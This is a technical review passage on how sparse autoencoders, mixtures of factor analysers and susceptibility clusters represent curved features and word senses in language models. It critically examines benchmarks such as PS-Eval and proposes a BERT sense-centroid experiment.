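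One alternative to the ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces each atom with a small group of directions and limits the number of active groups. In Mistral-7B, one such group contained the complete ring of months, which an ordinary SAE spread mainly over 12 latents. Removing the part of an activation in that group's subspace reduced the model's probability of naming a month next, from 86.1% to 40.9%, while removing a random subspace had no visible effect.

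Dalili and Mahdavi applied an SAE with 4,096 groups of six directions each to GPT-2 and compared it with three kinds of ordinary SAE. A simple classifier using one group was 86.2% accurate at identifying which weekday, colour or other member of a family a text mentioned. The best ordinary SAE reached 68.9% with up to six latents. The model kept 98.7% of its performance when the group SAE's reconstructions replaced its activations, compared with over 99% for the ordinary SAEs. Short descriptions predicted the activity of groups less well than that of single latents, perhaps because one group can cover several values.

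### What SAEs do with curves in practice

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, describe an activation as a sum of points, each from a different curve or surface. If every curve is a straight ray from the origin, this is the ordinary claim that features are directions. They distinguish several ways an SAE could represent a curve. It *captures* the curve if the same few atoms are active everywhere on it and only their strengths change. It *shatters* the curve if separate atoms are active on separate stretches. In *dilution*, many redundant atoms overlap, and no small group accounts for the whole curve.

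Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and examined the curves that represent temperatures, colours, years and weekdays, among others. For each curve, they selected the most useful latents one by one and measured how much of the curve's variance the selection explained. The explained variance kept rising long after they had selected more latents than the number of dimensions the curve occupies. They conclude that SAEs mostly dilute these curves. Since many sets of latents can cover the same curve, this might also explain why two SAEs trained on the same model learn different latents.

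Many latents each responded to one part of a curve, with a strength that rose and fell smoothly, and neighbouring latents overlapped. For years, however, some latents responded to the last digit, becoming active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. Twenty such latents could identify every year of a century, so they are more like directions shared by many years than latents that each cover one part of a curve. Llama's tokenizer may partly explain this pattern, because it splits "1987" into "198" and "7".

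Bhalla and colleagues also moved activations gradually from the centre of one value to the centre of the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, and the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly. At least for these tasks, the positions between the centres affect the model's answers.

Their comparison of methods for grouping latents casts doubt on the cosine-similarity search that led Engels and colleagues to the circles. Cosine similarity failed to group latents for the same curve, but grouping latents that were active on the same inputs worked well. One reason is that the two axes of a plane can be at right angles, so their cosine similarity is zero even though they belong to one feature. The comparison covered only nine latents, three each for colours, weekdays and temperature, so cosine similarity may still find some features and miss others.

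### A sense that varies by degree

These results matter for words whose senses shade into each other. "Chicken" can mean an animal or its meat, and a carcass at the butcher's is somewhere between them. Suppose that the word's occurrences lie on a quarter of a circle,

$$3\cos\theta\,A + 3\sin\theta\,M$$

where $A$ is a direction for animals and $M$ is a direction for meat, at right angles. A hen in a farmyard is at 0 degrees, a roast is at 90 and the carcass is at 45. The two atoms $A$ and $M$ can reproduce every occurrence. But the carcass needs a total strength of 4.24 from these atoms, compared with 3 from an atom of its own, so a penalty on strength favours extra latents along the arc. One might respond mostly to slaughter and another to shopping for meat. They would look like additional senses, although the occurrences form one continuous arc.

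The same can happen when the vectors lie on a straight line. If the vector for "bank" as a lender varies from $4W+F$ to $4W+5F$, where $W$ stands for the word and $F$ for finance, its angle from $W$ varies from 14 to 51 degrees. An SAE that can activate only one latent per vector would need seven latents to keep the error below 5% of each vector's length. The number of latents for a word can therefore differ from the number of its senses and from the number of its visible clusters.

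One could distinguish a continuum from a gap between senses by ordering sentences from animal to meat according to human ratings and plotting the strength of each latent. If latents with overlapping ranges rise and fall in turn, they probably cover a continuum. If one latent stops abruptly where another starts, with few sentences between them, a gap is more likely. An SAE can introduce sharp cut-offs of its own, so one should also look for the gap in the activations.

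### Why learned directions form groups

In *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024), Yuxiao Li and colleagues studied how the directions of different latents are arranged in Gemma 2 2B. At a small scale, they found rough parallelograms like the one formed by "man", "woman", "king" and "queen", which became clearer after they removed unrelated directions such as word length. At a larger scale, latents that were active in the same documents tended to point in similar directions. Latents for mathematics and code, for example, occupied their own part of the space.

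Earlier that year, Jake Mendel had argued in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* that such patterns must reflect something the superposition hypothesis leaves out. The hypothesis explains why a model would spread its directions out to limit interference, but not why the direction for "Monday" is closer to the one for "Tuesday" than to the one for "granite". If only the amount of overlap mattered, exchanging the meanings of any two directions would not make the model worse.

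Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) offer a possible answer in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, where they question the assumption that overlap between features is always harmful. The standard toy networks mostly received features that occur independently. But if two features often occur together, some overlap can help, because the presence of one is evidence for the other.

Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to compress lists of which of 10,000 common words appear in passages of Wikipedia. Each word was a feature with its own direction, so the researchers knew the true features in advance. With 200 dimensions, the directions formed groups by meaning, such as sports and personal names. The groups were weaker with 800 dimensions, where the network had more room to keep words apart, but they returned when the researchers penalised large weights, as developers commonly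 do when they train language models.

The directions for the months also formed a circle. In Wikipedia, "January" appears more often with "December" and "February" than with "August", and this pattern of co-occurrence is also circular. "Christmas" lay near "December", so a passage that mentioned December made the reconstruction of "Christmas" more accurate. The network's only information about calendars was which words occur together.

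This answers the part of Mendel's argument that depends on independent features, though a network that compresses lists of words is much simpler than a language model. The answer also weakens the inference from a circle to a multidimensional feature, because twelve one-dimensional features, one per month, are enough to produce a circle if their co-occurrence follows the calendar.

Prieto and colleagues therefore distinguish features that mark the presence of something from features that encode a value, such as a coordinate. Values can produce shapes without any correlation in the data. The researchers trained a network to predict the direction from one American city to another, with each pair of cities appearing only once. Linear probes recovered a map from the network's vectors, with an $R^2$ of 0.98 on cities not used to fit the probes. Keeping only the two coordinates reduced the network's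 accuracy slightly, from 98% to 93%, while removing them reduced it to 22%. Interventions by Engels and colleagues suggest that the circle of weekdays also encodes a value, at least when a model does calendar arithmetic.

Groups of SAE directions can also have a simpler cause. If the SAE has mixed atoms $(4W+3F)/5$ and $(4W+3R)/5$ for the lender and riverside senses of "bank", where $R$ is a direction for rivers, their cosine similarity is 0.64 because both contain the word's direction $W$. A similar mixed atom for "loan" would share only the finance direction $F$ with the lender atom, for a similarity of 0.36. The two senses of "bank" would be closer to each other than the lender sense is to "loan", even with no correlation between the underlying features. A tight group of latents can therefore indicate a shared word, a shared topic, a curve or words that occur in the same documents.

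### A centre and a few local directions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, combine clusters and directions in one model. They divide activation space into regions, and each region has a centre and a small set of directions for the variation around it. The method is a *mixture of factor analysers*, which the machine-learning researchers Zoubin Ghahramani and Geoffrey Hinton described in 1996. An activation $x$ in region $k$ has the form

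$$x = \mu_k + L_k z + \epsilon$$

where $\mu_k$ is the centre, the columns of the matrix $L_k$ are the local directions, $z$ contains the position along each of them and $\epsilon$ is noise. In contrast to the strengths in an SAE, the positions in $z$ can be negative. The model assumes that $z$ follows a standard bell-shaped distribution, which gives the activations as a whole the density

$$p(x) = \sum_k \pi_k\,\mathcal N\!\left(x \mid \mu_k,\; L_kL_k^{\top}+\Psi\right)$$

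Here $\pi_k$ is the share of activations in region $k$, $\mathcal N$ is the bell-shaped density with the given centre and covariance, and $\Psi$ is the noise covariance, shared by all regions. Training starts with centres from k-means, then adjusts the centres, directions, shares and noise together to maximize the probability of the observed activations.

The probability that a new activation belongs to region $k$ is that region's term in this sum divided by the total. An activation near a border can belong partly to several regions. Without local directions, the method is a probabilistic form of clustering. If there is only one region, it is ordinary factor analysis, which uses the same directions for every activation.

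The earlier "bank" example shows how much freedom the model has. The vector for an occurrence is $4W$, plus $3F$ or $3R$ for the sense, plus $2S$ if "bank" is the subject of a verb. One region can describe all four combinations, with the centre

$$\mu = 4W+1.5F+1.5R+S$$

and two local directions, $D=(F-R)/\sqrt2$ for the sense and $S$ for the grammar. "The bank raised its rates" is then at +2.12 on $D$ and +1 on $S$, which gives $4W+3F+2S$. Alternatively, the model could use a region for each sense, with $S$ as the only local direction in both, or four regions with no local directions. All three descriptions are exact, so the sense can be a direction or a region, depending on how many regions are available.

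If a region is available, the training objective favours splitting the senses when there is a gap between them. Suppose the two senses are equally common and the occurrences of each spread along $D$ with a standard deviation of 0.5. Using two regions instead of one then raises the average log-probability of an occurrence by about 0.78. If the occurrences formed a single bell curve along $D$, a second region would bring no improvement. In principle, the method could therefore help determine whether BERT's senses have gaps between them, which the plots of 2019 and 2020 left open.

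The one-region description also has an ambiguity that dictionaries lack. Rotating the two local directions within their plane, along with the positions, leaves every probability unchanged. The model identifies the plane that contains sense and grammar, but not which axes within it separate them. Shafran and colleagues therefore treat the whole local subspace as the meaningful unit.

### Regions in Gemma and Llama

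The researchers trained 12 mixtures on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using two layers of each model and 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions. Each mixture used 100 million activations, and each region had ten local directions. SemCor has 33,362 senses, so even the largest mixtures cannot give every sense its own region.

Some regions were narrow and contained mostly one word, while others covered a topic such as film genres. The share of narrow regions grew with the number of regions. Gemma's regions tended to follow individual tokens, but most of Llama's were still broad even when there were 32,000 of them. Broad topics often spanned several neighbouring regions. When a language model compared 670 regions with their three nearest neighbours, 61% shared a theme with at least one neighbour and 20% with all three.

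The most relevant example for word senses is a narrow region in Gemma for "secure". One local direction promotes words such as "encrypted" and "ciphertext", and another promotes "fastened" and "affixed", so the two meanings share a region but differ along local directions. Likewise, a region for "developing" has separate directions for symptoms, countries and drugs. These are selected examples, and the ambiguity about axes applies to them, but they show that a model of regions does not have to represent each sense as a separate cluster.

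Shafran and colleagues compared mixtures with SAEs by testing how well each method isolates one piece of information in an activation, so that changing it changes the model's answer as intended. In RAVEL, this information is a fact about a city, and in MCQA it is the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. The table gives accuracy in percent. It also includes PCA and a supervised method, DAS, which uses labelled examples to find one subspace for all inputs.

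| Model and task | PCA | SAE | Mixture | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, MCQA | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
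| Llama, MCQA | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

The mixture beat the SAE on all eight tasks, by 4 to 15 points. Part of the advantage may come from the training data. For this test, the researchers trained new mixtures of only 25 to 250 regions on the benchmarks' own training examples, and took the other methods' scores from the paper that introduced the benchmark.

The mixtures also did well at steering, which means changing activations to make the model write about a chosen topic. The researchers moved an activation partway towards a region's centre and had a language model rate the resulting text for relevance and fluency. The median combined score was about twice that of SAE latents in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, where layer 8 was an exception. The higher scores came from greater relevance, since the text was slightly less fluent on average. Telling the model what to discuss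 worked better than either method.

The two methods reconstructed activations about equally well. With 32,000 regions, the mixture had a lower squared error than the SAE in two of the four layers and a higher error in the other two, although Shafran and colleagues write that the SAEs always did better. The mixture is also larger, containing 352,000 centres and local directions compared with about 65,000 atoms in the Gemma SAE.

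Shafran and colleagues also report that 96% of a mixture's reconstruction, measured by the lengths of its parts, was interpretable, compared with 29% for the SAEs. The measure favours the mixture, because its reconstruction has only two parts, the centre and the local offset. The centre is long because it includes whatever all activations have in common, and its whole length counts as interpretable if the region has a readable description.

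### Whether regions are basic

The mixture can imitate shared directions, so its strong results do not show that models organise their activations by region. In the "bank" example with one region per sense, it learns the subject direction $S$ twice, and the method does not check that the two copies agree. Copies of the same feature in thousands of regions should point the same way if the direction claim is right, but if regions are basic, the direction that marks a subject might differ between financial words and words about rivers. A benchmark score does not test this directly, but comparing local subspaces between regions would.

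As a control, Shafran and colleagues fitted a single factor analyser, with one centre and as many directions as one region of the mixture of factor analysers. On RAVEL, it scored as well as the mixture, so dividing the space into regions can't explain the mixture's advantage over SAEs there. On MCQA, it reached only about 35% in both models, compared with 80.2% and 70.5% for the mixture.

They take the MCQA result as evidence that complex tasks need local structure. But the mixture had at least 100 regions for this task, so it had at least 100 times as many directions as the single analyser. PCA, which like the single analyser uses the same directions everywhere, scored 77.9% in Gemma and 74.3% in Llama, and its Llama score was higher than the mixture's. DAS exceeded 91% in both models with one subspace. The position of the answer therefore seems to lie in a shared subspace, and the single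 analyser may have had too few directions to find it.

Another experiment seems to support treating centres as locations. Moving an activation towards a centre steered the model much better than adding the centre to it, with average scores of 0.24 and 0.12 for one layer of Gemma. Shafran and colleagues infer that centres encode absolute positions. However, adding a centre also adds a second copy of what all activations share, just as adding the finance centroid of "bank" would mostly add what all uses of the word share. Subtracting the average of all activations from the centre before adding it would be a fairer test of whether the centre acts as a direction.

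Shafran and colleagues report that adding a local direction to an activation from outside its region often promoted the same narrower topic. A direction that was meaningful only within its region, like the dataset-level concepts that Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed for BERT, should not have this effect. The evidence consists of examples, but it is consistent with the view that many local directions are shared across regions, though the mixture detected them in one.

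For now, the mixture is best understood as a good description of activations. It summarises each activation with one region and ten numbers, and its regions are useful for steering. Researchers choose the number of regions, as they choose the size of an SAE, and a sense of "secure" that is a direction in one mixture could become a region in a larger one.

### Clusters of responses to changed training

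All the clusters described so far consist of activations or directions learned from them. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, instead group pieces of text by how parts of a model would respond if that text became slightly more common in training. They call the measured response a *susceptibility*.

Consider a context $x$ followed by a token $y$, such as "They fished from the" followed by "bank". The researchers make many small random changes to the model's weights $w$, staying close to the trained values. For each attention head $C$, they compute

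$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\operatorname{Cov}\!\left[\phi_C(w),\; \ell_{xy}(w)-L(w)\right]$$

where $\phi_C$ is a quantity that depends on that head, $\ell_{xy}$ is the model's loss when it predicts $y$ after $x$, and $L$ is its average loss on all text. The covariance is large if changes that affect the head also affect this prediction more or less than others. Each piece of text then has a vector with one number per head. Two pieces of text have similar vectors if their predictions depend on the heads in similar ways.

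Gordon and colleagues computed these vectors for 780,000 pieces of text in Pythia-14M, a very small language model. They linked each vector to its nearest neighbours and looked for groups with many internal links and few external ones, so they didn't have to rely on gaps in a UMAP plot. They found 510 interpretable clusters. Some separate uses of one token, much as sense clusters do. For example, asterisks for multiplication and asterisks for emphasis are in different clusters, as are full stops in decimal numbers and full stops that end sentences. Other clusters contain different words with the same function, such as "thus" and "therefore".

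About half of the 510 clusters had a matching latent in SAEs trained on Pythia-70M, so two methods that start from different measurements find some of the same patterns. The SAEs came from a different model, though, so unmatched clusters could reflect differences between the models as well as between the methods. The members of clusters found in the smallest Pythia model still grouped together in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

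Gordon and colleagues explain these clusters by showing that each susceptibility vector is a weighted sum of the model's responses to patterns in the training data, minus a constant. A cluster forms when one pattern that the model has learned dominates the sum for many pieces of text. The clusters can therefore be real groups even if they are not the smallest units of the explanation.

Clusters of susceptibility vectors also group text by a different property from the 2019 clusters. BERT's vector for "bank" represents the word together with the words on both sides, whereas a susceptibility vector concerns the prediction of "bank" from the words before it. "She deposited the money in the" and "They fished from the" lead to "bank" for different reasons, so the two occurrences might be in different clusters. "We walked to the bank" is ambiguous, and a later mention of a loan or a canoe would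 settle the sense without changing the susceptibility vector for "bank".

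## Sparse autoencoders tested on words with several meanings, 2025–2026

Research on feature splitting has mostly used test cases such as base64 text, first letters and weekdays. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether SAEs have different latents for different meanings of the same word. The scores depend on whether an SAE has learned shared directions or one latent per sense, so the test links latents to sense clusters less directly than it seems to.

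### The most active latent in two sentences

The test, PS-Eval, takes its sentences from Word-in-Context (WiC), a dataset of sentence pairs that share a word. A label marks whether the word has the same meaning in both sentences. Minegishi and colleagues selected 1,112 pairs in which the shared word is a single token in GPT-2 Small. The word has the same meaning in half of these pairs.

The researchers put each sentence into a template with a slot for the shared word, recorded GPT-2's activation at that word and noted which SAE latent was most active. Two sentences should have the same top latent if the word means the same thing in both, and different top latents if it doesn't. A pair of sentences containing "space" has four possible outcomes, because the meanings can match or differ and so can the top latents.

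| Pair of sentences | Meaning | Same top latent | Different top latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| "They stopped at an open space in the jungle" and "The space between his teeth" | Same | True positive | False negative |
| "The astronauts walked in outer space without a tether" and "The space between his teeth" | Different | False positive | True negative |

Recall is the share of same-meaning pairs with the same top latent, and specificity is the share of different-meaning pairs with different top latents. Because there are equal numbers of both kinds of pair, accuracy is the average of recall and specificity. An SAE whose top latent matched in every pair would have 50% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.667. An SAE that activated latents at random would also have 50% accuracy, but its specificity would be almost 100%.

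The template matters because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, and in "The space between his teeth", nothing before "space" indicates its meaning. The template seems to solve this by repeating the word after the sentence, but the activation then comes from a mention of the word in a fixed phrase, whereas the 2019 clusters consisted of words in ordinary use.

### Scores by size, activation function and layer

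Minegishi and colleagues trained their main SAEs on activations from layer 4, with a penalty on the total strength of feature activations. They repeated the comparison of dictionary sizes at layer 6.

| Latents in the SAE | Accuracy at layer 4 (%) | Accuracy at layer 6 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 6,144 | 60.1 | 49.8 |
| 12,288 | 63.3 | 62.0 |
| 24,576 | 65.9 | 63.7 |
| 49,152 | 66.7 | 65.5 |
| 98,304 | 65.8 | 66.9 |

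They conclude that accuracy levels off at about 49,152 latents. This fits the results for layer 4, but accuracy at layer 6 was still rising slowly. With 1,112 pairs, the standard error of each score is about 1.4 points, so the last change in accuracy in either column is too small to interpret.

They also compared the ordinary activation function, ReLU, with JumpReLU and TopK, and ranked them in that order by F1 score. Since the two halves are equally large, we can work out the accuracy from the recall $R$ and the F1 score:

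$$\text{accuracy} = 1 + R - \frac{R}{F_1}$$

| SAE at layer 4 | Recall (%) | F1 | Implied accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 90.3 | 0.762 | 72 |
| JumpReLU, starting threshold 0.001 | 99.5 | 0.667 | 50 |
| JumpReLU, starting threshold 0.0001 | 98.0 | 0.659 | 49 |
| TopK, 384 active latents | 62.0 | 0.655 | 67 |
| TopK, 192 active latents | 75.4 | 0.617 | 53 |
| TopK, 96 active latents | 88.1 | 0.649 | 52 |

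JumpReLU ranks above TopK only because F1 is higher when SAEs have the same top latent. The JumpReLU SAEs had the same top latent in nearly every pair, regardless of meaning, so they did no better than chance. The TopK SAE with 384 active latents was right about two thirds of the time. But at layer 6 its advantage disappeared, as its recall and precision there imply an accuracy of only 52%. One TopK SAE also scored higher than both JumpReLU SAEs at that layer.

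ReLU had the highest F1 score at both layers. However, its implied accuracy of 72% is higher than the 65.9% in the first table for what appear to be the same settings, so differences of a few points mean little. The ReLU SAE used an average of 531 latents to describe a vector of 768 numbers, and even the sparsest TopK SAE used 96, so these SAEs were a poor test of the claim that an activation is a sum of a *few* directions.

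Specificity rose from about layer 6 onwards, which Minegishi and colleagues take as evidence that GPT-2 distinguishes meanings in its deeper layers. They also found that SAEs trained on the output of the attention heads had much higher specificity but a lower F1 score than those trained on the residual stream (the running total that the skip connections carry forward). They conclude that attention helps to distinguish meanings.

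Both conclusions are plausible, but Minegishi and colleagues' own calculation for random latents shows that specificity alone can't establish them. Reconstruction errors also grew in the deeper layers, so the top latent may simply have become less consistent. The attention heads' output consists of information drawn from the context and lacks most of the stored word vector, so its top latent could change from sentence to sentence even when the word's meaning stays the same.

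By default, Minegishi and colleagues trained their SAEs on WiC sentences, so some latents may fit particular test sentences. When they trained on general web text instead, recall was higher and precision lower at all three dictionary sizes they compared, as one would expect if training on WiC produces narrower latents.

### How the test treats shared directions

In the earlier example, "bank" has the activation $4W+3F$ when it means a lender and $4W+3R$ when it means a riverside, where $W$ is the direction for the word, $F$ for finance and $R$ for rivers. If an SAE recovers exactly these three directions, the latent for $W$ is the most active in both sentences, with strength 4. PS-Eval counts this as an error, although the latents for finance and rivers separate the senses perfectly.

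An SAE with one atom for each sense, $(4W+3F)/5$ and $(4W+3R)/5$, passes the same test. PS-Eval therefore favours a dictionary with an atom for each sense over one that combines shared directions to represent the senses. But it also penalises splitting a sense further. If the SAE has another atom for "bank" when it means a lender and is the subject of a verb, two sentences about lenders can have different top latents, which counts as a false negative.

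The ideal dictionary for PS-Eval would have exactly one dominant atom for each sense of each word. This may partly explain why ReLU did best, since a penalty on total strength encourages such atoms. It may also explain why accuracy levels off in larger dictionaries, if the benefit of adding atoms for new senses is offset by splitting other senses across several atoms.

Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the top latent may not represent the word's meaning, and one of their examples suggests that it sometimes doesn't. They multiplied the atom of each top latent by GPT-2's output matrix to find the next tokens it promotes. For "ball" in a sentence about a dance, these included "oons", "istics" and "park", which complete "balloons", "ballistics" and "ballpark", so the latent seems to represent "ball" as the beginning of a longer word. The result for "space" is more convincing, because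 the promoted tokens included "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity" for outer space and "occupied", "vacated" and "occupancy" for a gap.

### Comparing all active latents

Comparing the strengths of all latents would avoid the problem with $W$. The two senses have strengths (4, 3, 0) and (4, 0, 3) for $W$, $F$ and $R$, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.64. If $S$ stands for being the subject, two lender sentences that differ only in grammar have activations $4W+3F$ and $4W+3F+2S$, with a cosine similarity of 0.93. A threshold between 0.64 and 0.93 would separate the two senses and group the two lender sentences together. With one atom per cluster, both similarities would be zero.

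Minegishi and colleagues compared complete lists of feature strengths for pairs with different meanings. The lists were further apart than GPT-2's original activations, which they interpret as a clearer separation of meanings. That interpretation also requires the lists to stay close together when the meaning is the same, but the comparison doesn't include such pairs.

Another approach is to examine each latent's full range of strengths. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, criticise earlier tests for asking mainly whether a latent is active. For each latent, they estimate the distribution $f_i$ of its strength on text about each of $k$ concepts, and compute

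$$H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(f_i)$$

where $M$ is the average of the distributions and $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. After taking the square root and rescaling, they get a score from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Applied to the senses of "bank", the latent for $W$ would score 0 and the latent for finance would score 1.

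Fereidouni and colleagues used parts of speech, named entities, emotions and topics rather than word senses. For parts of speech in Gemma 2 2B, the average score was 0.34 for the model's own neurons, 0.54 for an SAE with about 16,000 latents and 0.60 for one with about 65,000. The order was the same on the other four datasets. But a latent scores 1 if it is active for only one concept, even if it responds to only a single sentence. Splitting latents into narrower ones can therefore raise the average without making them more basic.

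Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, examined nine other measures of SAE quality. They argue that preventing an SAE from mixing concepts must reduce its accuracy or sparsity, so a good measure of mixing should reflect this tradeoff. None of the nine clearly did. They suggest building measures on text with controlled meanings. PS-Eval partly does this by keeping the word fixed while its meaning varies.

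### Larger models

Minegishi and colleagues also ran PS-Eval on publicly available SAEs.

| Model | Same-meaning pairs with the same top latent (%) | Different-meaning pairs with the same top latent (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 94 | 62 | 66 |
| Pythia-70M | 72 | 68 | 51 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 74 | 70 | 52 |

The public SAE for GPT-2 did about as well as the SAEs trained on WiC, so training on the benchmark's own sentences can't account for all of the accuracy. In Gemma, the largest of the three models, the top latent contained almost no information about whether a word had the same meaning in both sentences. Lower-ranked latents may still separate the senses. The Gemma activations also came from layer 20, late in the network, and the researchers had chosen the words based on how GPT-2 splits text into tokens.

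*MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) describes a training method that produced latents for separate word senses in a larger version of GPT-2. Levinson trained an ordinary SAE together with a meta-SAE, the tool that Leask and colleagues had used to take atoms apart, and penalised atoms that the meta-SAE could easily reconstruct. An SAE trained without this penalty had one latent for "too", while one trained with it had separate latents for the senses "excessively" and "also". Similarly, "let" had one latent without the penalty and three with it, including one for suggestions such as "let's go" and another for giving permission.

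Levinson describes the original latents as blends of meanings. But the examples don't rule out that the "too" latent represents the word itself while other latents represent its meaning. In that case, the "too" latent should respond to both senses. The two latents that replaced it weren't easier to describe. A language model used each latent's description to distinguish real examples from altered ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.73 for the original "too" latent, and 0.68 and 0.17 for its replacements. Across all latents, the average score rose slightly, from 0.230 to 0.248.

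Levinson reports a similar split in Gemma 2 9B, where one latent had combined the food and web-browsing senses of "cookies". The SAEs for that model were not fully trained, so this is only preliminary evidence that the method works in larger models.

### Distance between senses and differences in predictions

A model may also use a distinction that is hard to see in the distances between its activations. In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) followed ambiguous words through GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 32B. They used 156 to 167 sentence pairs for words with unrelated meanings, such as "bank", and 86 to 94 for words that have acquired a new meaning, such as "mouse".

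At each layer, they measured the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between a word's activations in the two sentences. They also replaced the word's activation in one sentence with its activation from the other, then counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens matched the other sentence's. The table shows the results for unrelated meanings. The distances are means for GPT-2 and medians for the other models.

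| | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, distance | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama, distance | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen, distance | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| GPT-2, matching tokens after swap (%) | 34 | 77–79 | 96–97 |
| Llama, matching tokens after swap (%) | 28–34 | 73–78 | 95–96 |
| Qwen, matching tokens after swap (%) | 23–24 | 66–69 | 95 |

In all three models, the activations moved apart and then partly converged, but the predictions computed from them kept diverging. In GPT-2, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, rose from 2.1 in the early layers to 10.7 in the middle layers and 16.5 in the late layers. Words with related meanings showed the same pattern.

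Later layers could reduce the cosine distance between the activations without weakening the senses, because cosine distance depends on how much two activations have in common as well as on how they differ. For example, $4W+3F$ and $4W+3R$ have a cosine distance of 0.36. If later layers increased the shared part to $12W$, the distance would fall to 0.06, although the difference between the activations would still be $3F-3R$.

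The distance between two sense clusters does not measure how much the sense affects the model's output, because the output can depend strongly on one direction and weakly on another. When Scott and colleagues set the activations at one layer of Llama to zero, the distances in later layers fell by no more than about 15%, but the differences in predictions almost disappeared.

The experiments are weaker evidence about word senses. In some pairs, such as "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs", the words that show which meaning is intended come after the ambiguous word. The activations of "pen" must then be identical at every layer, so the distance between them can't measure a difference in meaning. As a control, Scott and colleagues used sentences with the same words in a different order, but they did not compare different sentences that use a word in the same sense.

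Swaps in the middle layers are better evidence than late swaps that the activation already contains much of what determines the next token. After the last layer, the prediction at a position depends only on the activation there, so replacing that activation has to replace the prediction. Scott and colleagues also describe multiplying activations by the output matrix without rescaling them first, so part of the growing difference between predictions could come from longer activations. Doubling the length of two activations makes the predictions more extreme but leaves the cosine distance between the activations unchanged.

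Scott and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Matthew Ma and others that also found that senses move apart and then closer together in Llama and Qwen models, after correcting for the similarity between unrelated activations. They also cite a 2024 study by Luca Capone and others in which models' ratings of word similarity agreed moderately with people's ratings but only weakly with the distances between the models' own embeddings.

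### A direct comparison for BERT

As of October 2026, no published study appears to fit an SAE to BERT and compare its latents with annotated sense clusters. The closest work uses dictionary learning to identify word senses. *Sparsity Makes Sense* (Berend, 2020) rewrote contextual embeddings as sparse sums of dictionary atoms and recorded which atoms were active with which senses, achieving an F-score of 78.8 on five standard test sets. *Combating the Curse of Multilinguality in Cross-Lingual WSD* (Berend, 2022) combined sparse sums with models trained on individual languages and raised the average score across 17 languages from 62.0 to 68.5.

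These results show that sparse sums preserve information about word senses. The atoms could still be either shared features or representations of individual senses, because both kinds could predict the labels.

A direct comparison of sense centroids and SAEs would start with the same word occurrences for both. Researchers could run each SemCor sentence through BERT separately, take the embeddings of its words and compute the centroid of each sense. They would then train SAEs on a large collection of other text, excluding every sentence that contains a test word so that the SAEs can't learn an atom for a sense such as "bank as lender".

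Let $g$ be the gap between the two centroids for "bank", and let $\hat g$ be the gap between the averages of the SAE's reconstructions. The share of the gap that the SAE explains is

$$1 - \frac{|g-\hat g|^2}{|g|^2}$$

Researchers would compute this for several dictionary sizes and limits on the number of active latents, using SAEs trained with and without the test words. If senses are sums of shared directions, a few latents should explain most of the gap even for words left out of training. If larger dictionaries mainly add latents for individual senses, increasing the dictionary size should help more with words included in training than with words left out. A dictionary of random directions with the same number of active latents would show how much of the gap an SAE could explain by chance.

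K-means can serve as the clustering baseline, trained on the same text and with as many centres as the SAE has latents. Replacing each activation with its nearest centre gives another $\hat g$. An SAE can combine several atoms, so it has more numbers to adjust and may explain more of the gap for that reason alone. It is more useful to compare how much less of the gap each method explains when the test words are left out.

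*LIAAD at SemDeep-5 Challenge* (2019) describes a ready-made alternative with labelled clusters. It extends the sense centroids computed from BERT embeddings of SemCor to cover over 117,000 WordNet senses, and applies them to WiC, the source of the PS-Eval sentences.

Random variation in small samples would limit how much of the measured gap the directions could explain. Suppose the true gap has a squared length of 5 and the occurrences of each sense have an average squared distance of 10 from its true centre. With seven occurrences per sense, random variation adds about $2 \times 10/7 = 2.9$ to the squared length of the measured gap. Even a perfect set of directions would explain only about 63% of that squared length. The test therefore needs words with many labelled occurrences. It should also include both related and unrelated senses. Comparing the latents with the students' arrangements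 collected by Nair and colleagues could show whether the latents reflect how closely senses are related.

The last step would be an intervention like the one described earlier for "She called the bank", but with finance and river latents chosen from other words. If the sentence continues "to ask about the [masked word]", BERT's guesses for the masked word should shift from terms like "loan" towards terms like "flood". Adding the difference between the two "bank" centroids would show how large a shift is possible, and adding a random vector of the same length would show how much any disturbance changes the guesses. The experiment would have to use a layer well before the last, so that later layers can carry the change from "bank" to the masked word.
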